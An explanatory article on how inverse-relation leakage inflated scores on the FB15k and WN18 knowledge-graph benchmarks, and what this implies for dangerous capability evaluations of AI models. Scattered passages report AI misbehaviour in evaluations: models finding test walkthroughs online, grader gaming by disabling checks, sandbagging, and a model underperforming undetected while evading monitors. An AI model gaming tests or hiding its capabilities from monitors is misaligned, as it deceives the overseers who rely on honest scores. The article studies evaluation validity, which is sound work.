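# What leaked knowledge-graph benchmarks teach about testing AI models for dangerous capabilities

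## Knowledge graphs, test sets and dangerous capability evaluations

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare computer systems. It leaks when a system can get the answers in a way that wouldn't be possible in real use, so the score overstates what the system can do. Between 2013 and 2020 this happened on a large scale in research on knowledge graphs, which are databases of simple facts. In FB15k and WN18, the field's two standard benchmarks, a program could get most of the test answers by reversing facts in its training data. AI developers now use benchmarks to test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. The scores help them decide what protections the model needs, but can mislead for some of the same reasons as the knowledge-graph scores.

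### Facts with a blank in them

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple: a subject, a relation and an object. For example:

- (Ludwig van Beethoven, profession, composer)
- (Barack Obama, parent of, Natasha Obama)
- (flower, hypernym of, sunflower)
- (sunflower, hyponym of, flower)

The people, words and things in the triples are called the graph's entities. A hypernym is the broader of two words and a hyponym is the narrower, so the last two triples are the same fact written in two directions. Two relations paired in this way are called inverse relations.

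Large graphs hold billions of facts but still have gaps. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2020) notes that over 70% of the people in Freebase, a widely used graph, had no known place of birth. Link prediction is the task of filling such gaps from the facts already in the graph. The program receives a triple with one blank, such as (Ludwig van Beethoven, profession, ?), scores every entity in the graph as a candidate for the blank, and sorts the candidates by score. Researchers judge the program by how high it ranks the true answer.

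Two measures turn a pile of ranks into one number. Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average of 1 divided by the rank. Hits@k is the share of queries with the true answer in the top k. Suppose that on five queries the true answer comes 1st, 2nd, 4th, 10th and 50th. Then

MRR = (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/10 + 1/50) / 5 = 1.87 / 5 = 0.374

and Hits@1 is 20%, Hits@3 is 40% and Hits@10 is 80%. If the worst rank slips from 50th to 500th, the MRR barely moves, to 0.370, while the plain average of the ranks jumps from 13.4 to 103.4. This sensitivity to a few bad misses is why researchers largely gave up the plain average. MRR mostly rewards getting the answer into the first few places.

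Some queries have several right answers. A program asked for a child of Barack Obama may rank Malia above Natasha when the expected answer is Natasha. "Filtered" ranking removes the other known right answers from the list before computing the expected answer's rank, so the program isn't penalized for ranking them high.

Most of the programs in this research were embedding models. An embedding model represents each entity and each relation as a vector, a list of numbers, and scores a triple by combining the three vectors. TransE, one of the first, treats a relation as a shift in space: start at the subject, add the relation, and you should land near the object. In symbols, with h for the subject, r for the relation and t for the object, the model aims at h + r ≈ t, and its score is the distance by which it misses, with a minus sign:

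score(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

In a two-dimensional example (real models use many more dimensions), Beethoven is at (2, 1) and "profession" is the shift (3, 1), so their sum is (5, 2). If "composer" is at (5, 2) and "painter" is at (4, 4), "composer" scores 0 and "painter" about −2.2, so "composer" ranks higher. The scheme is crude because the same "parent of" shift has to lead from Barack Obama to both of his daughters, which pushes the daughters' vectors together.

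Training starts with random vectors. It repeatedly takes a true triple, makes a false one by swapping in another entity, and adjusts the vectors until the true triple outscores the false one. The vectors can encode any regularity that helps separate true triples from false ones, whether or not it would be useful outside the benchmark.

### What a held-out test assumes

A program that had stored the test answers could score perfectly by looking them up. Researchers therefore divide the triples into a training set, a validation set for choosing the model's settings, and a test set held back until the end. They use the test score to estimate how well the model would perform on facts that nobody has yet recorded.

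Drawing the test set at random works only if the items are independent, meaning that no item in training gives away another in the test. Suppose a graph stores every fact twice, once in each direction, and a researcher holds out a random tenth of the triples. About nine in ten test triples will have their reverse in the training set, so the training set contains most of the test answers even though no triple appears in both sets.

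Leakage is when a test answer reaches the system being tested by a route that would not exist in the use the test represents. Letting a doctor read a patient's chart during a test of diagnosis is not leakage, because the doctor would have the chart in practice too. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Akrami, Saeef and colleagues, 2020) objects to mirrored facts for this reason. The two directions enter the graph together, so nobody ever needs to predict one when they already have the other.

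Test material can leak to an AI model during training or during the test itself. In training contamination, test items or close variants of them were in the training data. This can happen when a developer collects web pages for training and one of them contains an exam with its answer key. In solution contamination, the model finds the answers while taking the test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models at the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of models that went online to find walkthroughs for capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises with a hidden string as the prize. CAISI separates this from "grader gaming", in which a model exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring, for instance by disabling a program's built-in checks. Grader gaming inflates a score even when no answer has leaked. Solution contamination and grader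 gaming are both worse for agents, which are models that act through tools, because the ability to run code gives them many unintended ways to finish a task.

A shortcut baseline estimates how much of a score a suspected leak could explain. It is a deliberately simple method that uses only the leak. For a knowledge graph, it could be a rule that only reverses stored facts. For a multiple-choice test on hazardous biology, it could be a program that sees the answer options but never the question. If the baseline scores close to the best models, this does not prove that the models took the shortcut, but their scores are not evidence that they did anything better.

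### Recall and inference

Recall means giving an answer that was stored in training, or that is one trivial rewriting away from something stored. Inference means working out an answer that was neither. Many right answers fall somewhere between the two. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, divide this scale into three regions for language models. Memorization reproduces a text almost word for word and tends to fail once the wording changes much. Comprehension, which they define rather narrowly, still works when the text is paraphrased but relies on learned associations. In one of their examples, a model asked where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are can find the right option, "populated areas", from the link between the words alone. Reasoning is a search through intermediate steps, in which both what to do next and when to stop depend on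 the problem.

Contamination moves a test down this scale. A model that saw the test questions in training can answer them from memory. If it saw other questions of the same type, the effect depends on how many. Nwadike and colleagues suggest that a school mathematics problem may require real reasoning from a model that has seen three similar problems, but only pattern completion from one that has seen ten thousand. The same question can therefore measure different things in different models, which makes it hard to certify a question permanently as a test of inference.

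The line between recall and inference also depends on which rewritings count as trivial, and there is no agreed rule. Reversing "flower is a hypernym of sunflower" is trivial for a program with a one-line rule, but a language model may answer correctly in one direction and not in the other, a failure researchers call the reversal curse. A correct reversal could therefore count as recall, because the rewriting is mechanical, or as a small inference, because the model might well have missed it. Under one strict convention, a rewriting is trivial only if a fixed rule could perform it with no knowledge of the subject, which makes reversal trivial even for systems that are bad at it. A looser convention also includes whatever a competent reader does without thinking, such as changing the names in a story problem or converting units, so a good deal of apparent inference is classed as recall. A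 claim that a model "only memorised" an answer means little unless the person making it specifies which rewritings count as trivial.

### Tests that feed a decision

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help cause severe harm, and its result informs a decision on safeguards or release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how one developer does this. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

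The framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three domains and sets two capability thresholds in each. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards.

| Domain | "High" threshold | "Critical" threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering or synthesis cycle through connected equipment without human intervention |
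| Hacking | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened systems without human intervention, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI research | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by sustaining five times the 2024 pace of progress for several months |

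The safeguards must be in place before release at the High level, and must also cover development at the Critical level. OpenAI lists long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, separately among capabilities that it studies but does not yet track in this way.

In the biology row, the High threshold concerns *known* threats, and a model might cross it largely by recall, if it retrieves and explains material that a novice could not otherwise have found or followed. Only the Critical threshold concerns something new. So finding that a model recalled its answers does not show that the model is safe. It does make a good test score weaker evidence that the model would help equally well with other questions, which is what the evaluators want to know.

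OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, together with any doubts about the tests' soundness. The group can conclude that the model has reached the capability, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper study such as laboratory trials or outside evaluation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Other developers have taken similar approaches. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that the first version of Anthropic's policy tied capability levels to required protections and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them in time, and that frameworks of this kind have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

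A test without leaks can still fail to measure what it is meant to measure. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn that benchmark performance does not show that a model can help someone complete a whole experiment. They cite a randomised study of 153 people in which access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks, and a 2026 study in which novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. They also report a dissenting analysis, which argues that such studies overestimate how much of a barrier hands-on skill is. Answering written questions is more like the computer-based tasks than the laboratory work.

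On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes what followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Known vulnerabilities attract public write-ups, and OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a second test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra still far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that had not been publicly known. It could hardly have recalled those flaws, though it may have recalled the general techniques. In expert-led sessions it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control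 of a hardened operating system. On September 1 OpenAI declared that Astra had met the Critical threshold. These results don't show how much of the original 100% was recall, but the decision no longer depended on that score.

If the score had been inflated and the ability absent, OpenAI would have applied safeguards it did not need. The company estimated that monitoring its models during training and testing took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and expected the safeguards to obstruct some legitimate security work. A deflated score leads to the opposite mistake, releasing a dangerous model without the safeguards it requires. Scores come out too low when a model refuses the test questions, when testers give it poor tools, or when it underperforms on purpose, known as sandbagging. OpenAI's framework addresses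 the first two problems by testing a version that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, and by treating every result as a lower bound. Sandbagging is harder to handle. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade its monitors.

Since the second mistake could kill people, a developer has reason to tolerate a fair amount of the first. But a developer who suspects contamination also has reason to discount a high score, and one who discounts too freely will end up releasing a dangerous model as a harmless one. In tests of safeguards, contamination makes a model look safer instead of more dangerous. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking. If close variants of those attempts had been in its training data, that figure would be inflated, and the result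 would be too little protection against misuse.

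## How inverse relations leaked the answers in FB15k and WN18

### Building the two benchmarks

Bordes, Usunier and colleagues (2013) introduced FB15k and WN18 in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, along with TransE, a model that treats a relation as a shift in space. They wanted to compare TransE with older models on facts from two very different sources.

One source was WordNet, an electronic English dictionary and thesaurus. Its entities are word senses, so "score" meaning an evaluation and "score" meaning written music are two entities. Its relations are lexical, such as "hypernym" and "has part". The team reused a version that two of its members had helped prepare for an earlier paper. That version left out any sense that appeared in fewer than 15 triples and had 18 relations, hence the name WN18.

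The other source was Freebase, which then held about 1.2 billion triples on more than 80 million entities. Bordes and colleagues kept only entities that also appeared in Wikilinks, a database of links to Wikipedia, and only entities and relations with at least 100 mentions in Freebase. About 15,000 entities met these criteria, which is how FB15k got its name. The team also removed relations such as "!/people/person/nationality", where the exclamation mark means that the subject and object of "/people/person/nationality" are swapped. So they knew that the data could hold one fact in two directions, but they left in the inverse relations with their own names.

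| | FB15k | WN18 |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | 14,951 | 40,943 |
| Relations | 1,345 | 18 |
| Training triples | 483,142 | 141,442 |
| Validation triples | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Test triples | 59,071 | 5,000 |
| Share of all triples in training | 81.6% | 93.4% |

The FB15k triples were divided at random among the training, validation and test sets. TransE then beat every older model in the comparison. Its Hits@10 was 47.1% on FB15k, where the runner-up scored 44.1%, and 89.2% on WN18, where the runner-up scored 81.6%. The WN18 score looked especially good because the model was ranking more than 40,000 candidates.

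### One fact, two triples

When a new fact entered Freebase, the database stored it as two triples, one in each direction. Akrami and colleagues give the example of a film and its director:

- (A Room With A View, film/directed_by, James Ivory)
- (James Ivory, director/film, A Room With A View)

Freebase recorded which relations were the reverse of each other using a special relation called reverse_property, as in (film/directed_by, reverse_property, director/film). The University of Texas at Arlington's *Freebase Datasets for Robust Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Link Prediction Models* describes the reverse pairs as deliberate and counts them among the design choices that matter for modelling the real world. The pairs became a problem when they went through a random split.

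Suppose the split puts the first triple in the test set and the second in the training set. The test query is then (A Room With A View, film/directed_by, ?). A program can search the training set for triples that contain the film and find the one that begins with James Ivory. If it has also detected that director/film is the inverse of film/directed_by, it can reverse the triple to get the answer, without any other information about Ivory, the film or cinema.

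A program can easily work out which relations are inverses, because the training set contains both copies of most facts. For example, it can detect that film/directed_by and director/film connect the same pairs of entities in opposite order. FB15k's training set contains 169,170 such pairs of triples, which account for 338,340 of its 483,142 triples. Akrami and colleagues write that the task could largely reduce to inferring whether two relations form a reverse pair.

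Reversing the relation can also answer the query in the other direction, (?, film/directed_by, James Ivory), even though Ivory directed many films and the reversal returns all of those in the training set. Filtered ranking removes Ivory's other films from the list of candidates, provided that the benchmark contains each of them in both directions. The only film left from the reversal is then the correct answer.

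WordNet has the same structure for a different reason. Many lexical relations come in natural pairs, such as hypernym and hyponym, and fourteen of WN18's 18 relations form seven such pairs. Three more are symmetric, meaning each is its own inverse. If "begin" is in the same verb group as "start", then "start" is in the same verb group as "begin". A program doesn't have to learn which relations to pair for these three.

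An embedding model has no list of triples to search, but the leak can still reach it through its vectors. TransE aims at h + r ≈ t. Write **d** for the shift of film/directed_by and **g** for the shift of director/film. For every film and director whose two triples are both in the training set, training pushes towards

film + **d** ≈ director and director + **g** ≈ film

and both can hold only if **g** ≈ −**d**. The two shifts become opposites. Now take the leaked fact, of which only the director/film triple is in training. Training on it gives

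Ivory + **g** ≈ A Room With A View

and, since **d** ≈ −**g**,

A Room With A View + **d** ≈ Ivory

which is the test triple. If the film sits at (1, 4) and Ivory at (4, 2), then **g** is (−3, 2) and **d** is (3, −2), and the test triple gets a perfect score although the model never saw it.

DistMult, a slightly later embedding model, can pick up the leak even more directly. It multiplies the three vectors together number by number and adds up the products:

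score(h, r, t) = h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + … + hₖrₖtₖ

DistMult's scoring function is symmetric in h and t, so (h, r, t) and (t, r, h) get the same score. Rossi and colleagues call this a flaw because it treats every relation as symmetric. DistMult therefore cannot express the difference between "is the parent of" and "is the child of". On FB15k the flaw could be an advantage, because if training gives film/directed_by and director/film similar vectors, a test triple gets nearly the same score as its reverse in the training set.

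Besides the reverse pairs, FB15k has many other links between the same entities. Some facts in Freebase have more than two participants. An award nomination, for example, may involve an award, a film and two nominees. Freebase represented it with an extra node, called a mediator, linked to each participant. FB15k replaces the mediators with direct links between the participants, each named by joining the names of the two original relations. A nomination with four participants can therefore become links between six pairs of entities, in both directions. Akrami and colleagues found that 707 of FB15k's 1,345 relations were joined in this way, and that they account for about two-thirds of its triples.

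Some of these relations are near-duplicates of others. One FB15k relation links a football position to the people who have played it over their careers, and another links it to the people who play it for a particular team. Most footballers never change position, so the pairs that the two relations share make up 87% of one and 97% of the other. If the split puts one copy of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, the answer leaks without any reversal.

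### A model that could only read direct links

Toutanova and Chen (2015), in *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference*, measured how much a program could earn from such links alone. Their baseline scores a candidate triple (e₁, r, e₂) by checking whether the training set already connects e₁ and e₂ through some other relation, or in the opposite direction. Each combination of an existing relation r′ with the queried relation r has a learned weight, and the score is the sum of the weights that apply:

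score(e₁, r, e₂) = Σ w(r′, r), over every r′ for which (e₁, r′, e₂) is in training
 + Σ w⁻(r′, r), over every r′ for which (e₂, r′, e₁) is in training

For the query about the director of *A Room With A View*, the candidate James Ivory gets the weight for "director/film, in the opposite direction". That weight will be high because this link almost always accompanies a true film/directed_by triple in the training data. An actor in the film may get a smaller weight from a cast link. The thousands of entities with no link to the film all score zero.

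The model cannot chain two facts together, for instance by inferring a person's nationality from their birthplace and the country it lies in. It also cannot represent that two films or two directors are alike. Toutanova and Chen also tried a version with only entity features, which capture how often each entity fills a given slot (the United States is a common answer to questions about nationality), and a version with both kinds of features.

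For comparison, they trained embedding models, including their own implementation of DistMult, with the same training objective. The table gives their FB15k results without "type constraints", an optional filter that discards candidates of the wrong kind. They multiplied MRR by 100, so a perfect score is 100.

| Model | FB15k MRR | FB15k Hits@10 | WN18 MRR | WN18 Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity features only | 21.6 | 32.4% | 2.9 | 5.0% |
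| Direct links only | 77.9 | 80.4% | 93.8 | 93.9% |
| Direct links and entity features | 82.2 | 87.0% | 94.0 | 94.3% |
| DistMult, Toutanova and Chen's version | 55.5 | 79.7% | – | – |
| DistMult, earlier published results | 36.0 | 57.7% | 83.0 | 94.2% |
| Bilinear model, earlier published results | – | – | 89.0 | 92.8% |
| TransE, earlier published results | 32.0 | 53.9% | – | 89.2% |

On FB15k, the links-only model beat the paper's DistMult model by more than 22 points of MRR. On WN18, it scored 93.8, compared with a previous best of 89.0. With entity features added, it closed about 45% of the gap between that previous best and a perfect score.

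Toutanova and Chen then counted the test triples whose two entities were already directly linked in the training set, by any relation and in either direction. The share was 80.9% on FB15k and 94.0% on WN18. The links-only model's Hits@10 is within half a point of both figures, so it answered nearly every query that a link could answer and almost none of the others. Entity features added another 6.6 points on FB15k by guessing common answers, so a program that never combined two facts could put the right answer in its top ten for 87% of that test set.

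After this, a high score on either benchmark was no longer evidence of inference. Toutanova and Chen responded by removing these links from FB15k to build a harder version, later known as FB15k-237.

They found the links-only score "perhaps not so surprising" once they had counted the links, but they were surprised that the embedding models had done worse. DistMult used 500 numbers per entity and had the answers in its training data, yet its MRR was still far lower. It almost matched the links-only model on Hits@10, with 79.7% against 80.4%, so it ranked the right answer in the top ten about as often but ranked it first much less often. One would expect this from a model that had learned the leaked pattern only approximately, although similar totals don't prove that the two models succeeded on the same queries.

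Limited memory probably explains part of TransE's failure to recover more of the leaked answers. The model used 50 numbers for each entity and relation in FB15k, or about 815,000 in all, which is fewer than two per training triple. When Bordes and colleagues tested it on 50,000 triples from its own training set, it put the right answer in the top ten only 42.7% of the time. If it couldn't reliably reproduce a triple it had trained on, it couldn't reliably reverse one either. Toutanova and Chen's results for larger models fit this explanation. With type constraints, their DistMult's MRR rose from 35.2 to 55.8 and then 63.1 as they increased the size of its vectors from 10 to 100 and then 500. But larger vectors could also help a model to generalise, so this trend doesn't prove that memory was the limit.

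The gap took years to close. In *Re-evaluating Embedding-Based Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, Akrami, Guo and colleagues (2018) compared ten embedding and rule-learning models with the 2015 baseline, which still had the highest MRR on FB15k. The best published figure for an embedding model was 74.5, from a neural network called ConvE. A larger re-evaluation by Akrami and colleagues in 2020 provides direct evidence that ConvE benefited from the leak. They split ConvE's FB15k results by whether a test triple had a redundant counterpart. ConvE ranked the right answer first for 64.3% of the redundant triples and 37.3% of the rest. The second group may be harder for other reasons too, but a difference of 27 points is hard to explain without the leak.

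### How much of each test set leaked

Two pairs of figures for the size of the leak are in circulation, and writers often mix them up.

| Share of test triples | FB15k | WN18 |
|---|---|---|
| The two entities have any direct link in training | 80.9% | 94.0% |
| The exact reverse triple is in training | 70.3% (41,529 of 59,071) | 93.2% (4,658 of 5,000) |

The upper row is Toutanova and Chen's count, and the lower row comes from Akrami and colleagues in 2020. The upper count includes the lower one, because a reverse triple is one kind of direct link. Akrami and colleagues had confused the two in 2018, when they credited Toutanova and Chen with finding that the training set contained the inverses of 81% of FB15k's test triples. The 81% was for direct links of every kind.

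On FB15k the difference is about 6,300 test triples. Near-duplicate relations like the football-position ones account for up to 4,548 of them (2,701 in the same direction and 1,847 in reverse). So at least 1,700 or so have a link through a relation that is neither an inverse nor a near-duplicate. On WN18 the difference is only about 40 triples.

Not all of these remaining links are leaks. Toutanova and Chen give the example that a person who lives in a city is more likely to work there. A real graph might well record the home but not the workplace, so predicting the workplace from the home would be a fair, if modest, inference. Toutanova and Chen acknowledged this when they built their harder benchmark, but removed such links anyway to be safe. Reverse pairs can't be defended this way, because Freebase stored both directions at once. So a program could answer 80.9% of the test from direct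 links, but 70.3% is the safer figure for how much of it leaked through reversal. The lower figure is also the one to compare with the rule-based test of 2018, which only reversed stored facts.

To calculate the 70.3% figure, Akrami and colleagues had to know which relations were true inverses, so they needed the reverse_property list from the copy of Freebase used to build FB15k. The benchmark's creators could no longer remember the date of that copy. Akrami and colleagues compared the surviving copies and settled on the one from May 5, 2013, because it contained 99.54% of FB15k's triples.

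An ordinary random split is enough to explain these leaks, given how many triples had a reverse. FB15k's training set holds 81.6% of the triples, so a random split would produce a leak of 70.3% if about 86% of all triples had a reverse somewhere in the dataset (0.703 / 0.816 ≈ 0.86). That estimate also predicts that about 70% of training triples have their reverse in the training set, which matches the actual share. The same calculation for WN18 implies that over 99% of its triples had a reverse. WN18 leaked more partly because its creators held out only 6.6% of the triples, so almost every test triple's reverse was in the training set.

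### Two years without a repair

Toutanova and Chen published their baseline two years after the benchmarks appeared, but a referee had already noticed part of the leak. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published the reviews of the TransE paper, *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, and in them one anonymous referee calls the WordNet data "still very problematic". The referee had noticed that the test set included triples of symmetric relations whose reverses were in the training set, suspected that this was one reason such a simple model did so well, and suggested excluding them. Because it was hard to verify whether this was the main reason, the referee raised the paper's score anyway. The comment is marked as written after the authors' reply, which may be why the reply doesn't address it. The referee discussed only symmetric relations in WordNet, not the seven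 inverse pairs or Freebase.

A second referee had no serious complaint about the method because they considered the benchmarks standard, but this paper introduced FB15k.

The authors told the referees that the training and test sets of an earlier WordNet dataset had overlapped, and that they were using the corrected version. That version evidently still contained the reversed copies.

At the same conference, Socher, Chen and colleagues (2013) presented a dataset without the problem in *Reasoning With Neural Tensor Networks for Knowledge Base Completion*. They built their own test sets from WordNet and Freebase and filtered out what they called trivial test triplets. If the training set contained (e₁, similar to, e₂), they deleted both (e₂, similar to, e₁) and (e₁, type of, e₂) from the test. They told their referees that removing all direct links between test pairs had made the dataset much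 harder. Danqi Chen, one of the two lead authors, wrote the paper on the links-only baseline with Toutanova two years later.

Their filtering did not become the norm. The NeurIPS reviews of *Reasoning With Neural Tensor Networks for Knowledge Base Completion* suggest one reason. One referee was disappointed that the datasets and procedures differed from those in earlier work. Another objected that the models classified triples as true or false instead of ranking candidates, which made the results harder to compare with other papers. The referees had sound reasons for wanting comparable results, but their objections favoured the benchmarks that others already used.

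No document explains why nobody published a count of the reverse triples before 2015, so the rest is conjecture. Bordes and colleagues had removed the relations with exclamation marks, and readers of their paper could easily have assumed that this eliminated the reverse triples. A score of 99% on FB15k would have made people suspicious, but TransE got 47%, and its successors improved on it at a believable pace. These models were bad at memorizing the training triples, which may have helped hide the leak.

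The choice of baselines probably mattered as well. Bordes and colleagues compared TransE with six other methods, all of which learned vectors or matrices for the entities and relations, but not with a simple lookup. The closest thing to a lookup was a stripped-down TransE that ignored the relations and placed entities close together if they occurred together in training. On WordNet, this model ranked the right answer 304th out of 40,943 on average, better than every method except the full TransE. That may have been a sign that the test pairs were already together in the training set, but it was ambiguous, because related words tend to have neighbours in common anyway and the same model had the lowest Hits@10 of all on FB15k.

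## A rule that only reverses facts, and what it scored

Toutanova and Chen's baseline used every direct link between two entities, so its score mixed reversed facts with near-duplicates and fair inferences. *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues, 2017) used a narrower baseline called the Inverse Model, a program that can only reverse stored facts. The paper was mainly about ConvE, a neural network that uses a technique from image recognition, and compared it with the Inverse Model.

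### Finding the inverse pairs

The program first works out which relations are inverses. For any two relations r₁ and r₂, it finds the share of training triples (s, r₁, o) for which (o, r₂, s) is also in the training set. If the share is high enough, it treats r₁ and r₂ as inverses. The two can be the same relation, so the program also detects symmetric relations such as "verb group".

One might expect a perfect pair to show a share of 100%, but the random split has moved some of the partners into the validation and test sets. If a hypernym triple is in WN18's training set, its hyponym partner had only about a 93.4% chance of landing there too. On FB15k the chance is 81.6%. An early version of the paper describes a flat cut-off of 99%, which even a perfect pair would rarely reach. The later version subtracts the fractions of triples in the validation set (f_v) and the test set (f_t):

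threshold = 0.99 − (f_v + f_t)

FB15k: 0.99 − (50,000 + 59,071) / 592,213 = 0.99 − 0.184 = 0.806

WN18: 0.99 − (5,000 + 5,000) / 151,442 = 0.99 − 0.066 = 0.924

Each threshold is one percentage point below the average share expected of a perfect pair. If a rare relation has 100 training triples, chance typically moves its share by about four points on FB15k, so the program will miss some true pairs.

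### Ranking an answer

Dettmers and colleagues give the example of the test triple (feline, hyponym, cat), meaning that "cat" is a hyponym of "feline". The query is (feline, hyponym, ?). The program has already paired "hyponym" with "hypernym", so it looks for reversed triples outside the test set, finds (cat, hypernym, feline), and puts "cat" first. The same match answers the query in the other direction, (?, hyponym, cat).

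If there are k matches, the program puts them in the top k places in random order, so with two matches the right answer has a 50% chance of ranking first. If there is no match, the program gives the right answer a random rank, from 1 to 40,943 on WN18.

The random rank matters because some researchers handle ties leniently. A program that scored every unmatched entity zero would leave them all tied. Rossi and colleagues point out that the most lenient policy gives the right answer the best rank in the tie, so a model that scores all entities equally gets perfect results. They found that the original code for two published models, ConvKB and CapsE, used this policy, and that both models' FB15k scores changed hugely under a different one.

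### The scores

The table compares the corrected results with those of models published between 2015 and 2017. MRR is again multiplied by 100. A lower mean rank is better.

| Model | WN18 MRR | WN18 Hits@1 | WN18 Hits@10 | WN18 mean rank | FB15k MRR | FB15k Hits@1 | FB15k Hits@10 | FB15k mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 82.2 | 72.8% | 93.6% | 902 | 65.4 | 54.6% | 82.4% | 97 |
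| ComplEx | 94.1 | 93.6% | 94.7% | – | 69.2 | 59.9% | 84.0% | – |
| Gaifman | – | 76.1% | 93.9% | 352 | – | 69.2% | 84.2% | 75 |
| ANALOGY | 94.2 | 93.9% | 94.7% | – | 72.5 | 64.6% | 85.4% | – |
| R-GCN | 81.4 | 69.7% | 96.4% | – | 69.6 | 60.1% | 84.2% | – |
| ConvE | 94.3 | 93.5% | 95.6% | 374 | 65.7 | 55.8% | 83.1% | 51 |
| Inverse Model | 96.3 | 95.3% | 96.4% | 740 | 66.0 | 65.8% | 66.0% | 2,501 |

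Dettmers and colleagues write that the rule achieves state-of-the-art results on both benchmarks. On WN18 this is true for every measure except mean rank, though R-GCN ties with it on Hits@10. On FB15k the rule leads on no measure, coming second on Hits@1, fourth of six on MRR and last on Hits@10. But it matched the paper's new model, ConvE, on MRR, which reflects badly on the benchmark because the rule only reverses facts.

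"State of the art" here means only the best published score on a particular test. The rule can predict a fact only if the graph already contains its reverse. It would add nothing useful to Freebase, where both directions of a fact are entered together.

The rule's lead on WN18 also seems to depend on validation data that the embedding models weren't trained on. Only 94.0% of the test triples have their two entities directly linked in the training set, yet the rule's Hits@10 is 96.4%, and lucky guesses can't explain the difference. The rule probably searches all the data outside the test set, including the validation set. The validation set holds 3.3% of the triples, and almost every WN18 triple has a reverse, so it should add about 3.3 points to the 93.2% whose reverse is in training, for a total of 96.5%. The embedding models were trained on the training set alone and used the validation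 set to choose their settings. Without the validation triples, the rule would have scored about 93% and finished roughly level with the best of them.

When Rossi and colleagues later retrained 16 embedding models, the best MRR on WN18 was 95.1, still below the rule's 96.3. On FB15k, ComplEx reached 84.8, almost 19 points above the rule. That gap is weak evidence of inference, because a slightly broader shortcut could achieve most of the same gain. Toutanova and Chen's model, which used direct links and common answers, had already scored 82.2 in 2015.

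### Knowing or guessing

On FB15k, the rule's Hits@1 is 65.8% and its Hits@10 is 66.0%, so it almost never ranks the right answer between second and tenth. ConvE ranks it there for 27% of queries. The rule either finds the answer and usually ranks it first, or has no information to rank it by.

This also explains its terrible mean rank. If the rule guesses on the 34% of FB15k queries that it misses, the average rank of those guesses should be about half of 14,951, or 7,476. The other queries add almost nothing, so the overall mean should be about

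0.34 × 7,476 ≈ 2,540

and the reported figure is 2,501. The same calculation for WN18 gives 0.036 × 20,472 ≈ 737, against a reported 740. ConvE's mean rank of 51 on FB15k shows that its misses are mostly near misses. It must have picked up something about which entities are plausible answers, even when it couldn't identify the right one.

On WN18, the best embedding models score much more like the rule. ComplEx rises only from 93.6% at Hits@1 to 94.7% at Hits@10. We would expect this pattern from a model that had learned little besides reversing relations, although a model that was very good at the task could also produce it.

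### Errors in the baseline

The first published scores for the Inverse Model were wrong. Takuma Ebisu, a reader outside the team, found an error in the script, and Dettmers and colleagues posted corrected scores on March 28, 2018. They describe the new results as slightly worse for FB15k and slightly better for WN18, though the MRR on WN18 rose substantially, from 86.1 to 96.3. Before the correction, the rule had trailed the best models on that measure.

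In July 2018 the team also replaced ConvE's own FB15k scores, which they could not replicate, lowering its MRR from 74.5 to 65.7. Akrami and colleagues later re-ran the model and got 69.8, while Rossi and colleagues got 68.8.

The old scores kept appearing after the correction. In 2020 Akrami and colleagues quoted the rule's uncorrected Hits@1 on FB15k, 68.9%. The project's code page, *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings resources*, lists ConvE's old FB15k score directly below a warning not to use FB15k for research. People tend to check a baseline less carefully than a new model, but an error in this baseline could have changed the conclusion about a whole benchmark.

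### Why researchers kept using the leaky sets

Four of the models in the table (ComplEx, Gaifman, ANALOGY and R-GCN) date from 2016 or 2017, after Toutanova and Chen's warning. Dettmers and colleagues suggest that researchers kept using FB15k and WN18 because nobody had shown how severe the leak was.

That is hard to reconcile with what Toutanova and Chen published. They had counted the linked test pairs, and their links-only model scored 77.9 on FB15k, well above the 66.0 that the Inverse Model scored two years later. The Inverse Model did make the problem harder to explain away. A defender of the benchmarks could say that a model with a learned weight for each pair of relations was doing a modest kind of inference, but not that a program that only swaps subject and object was doing so.

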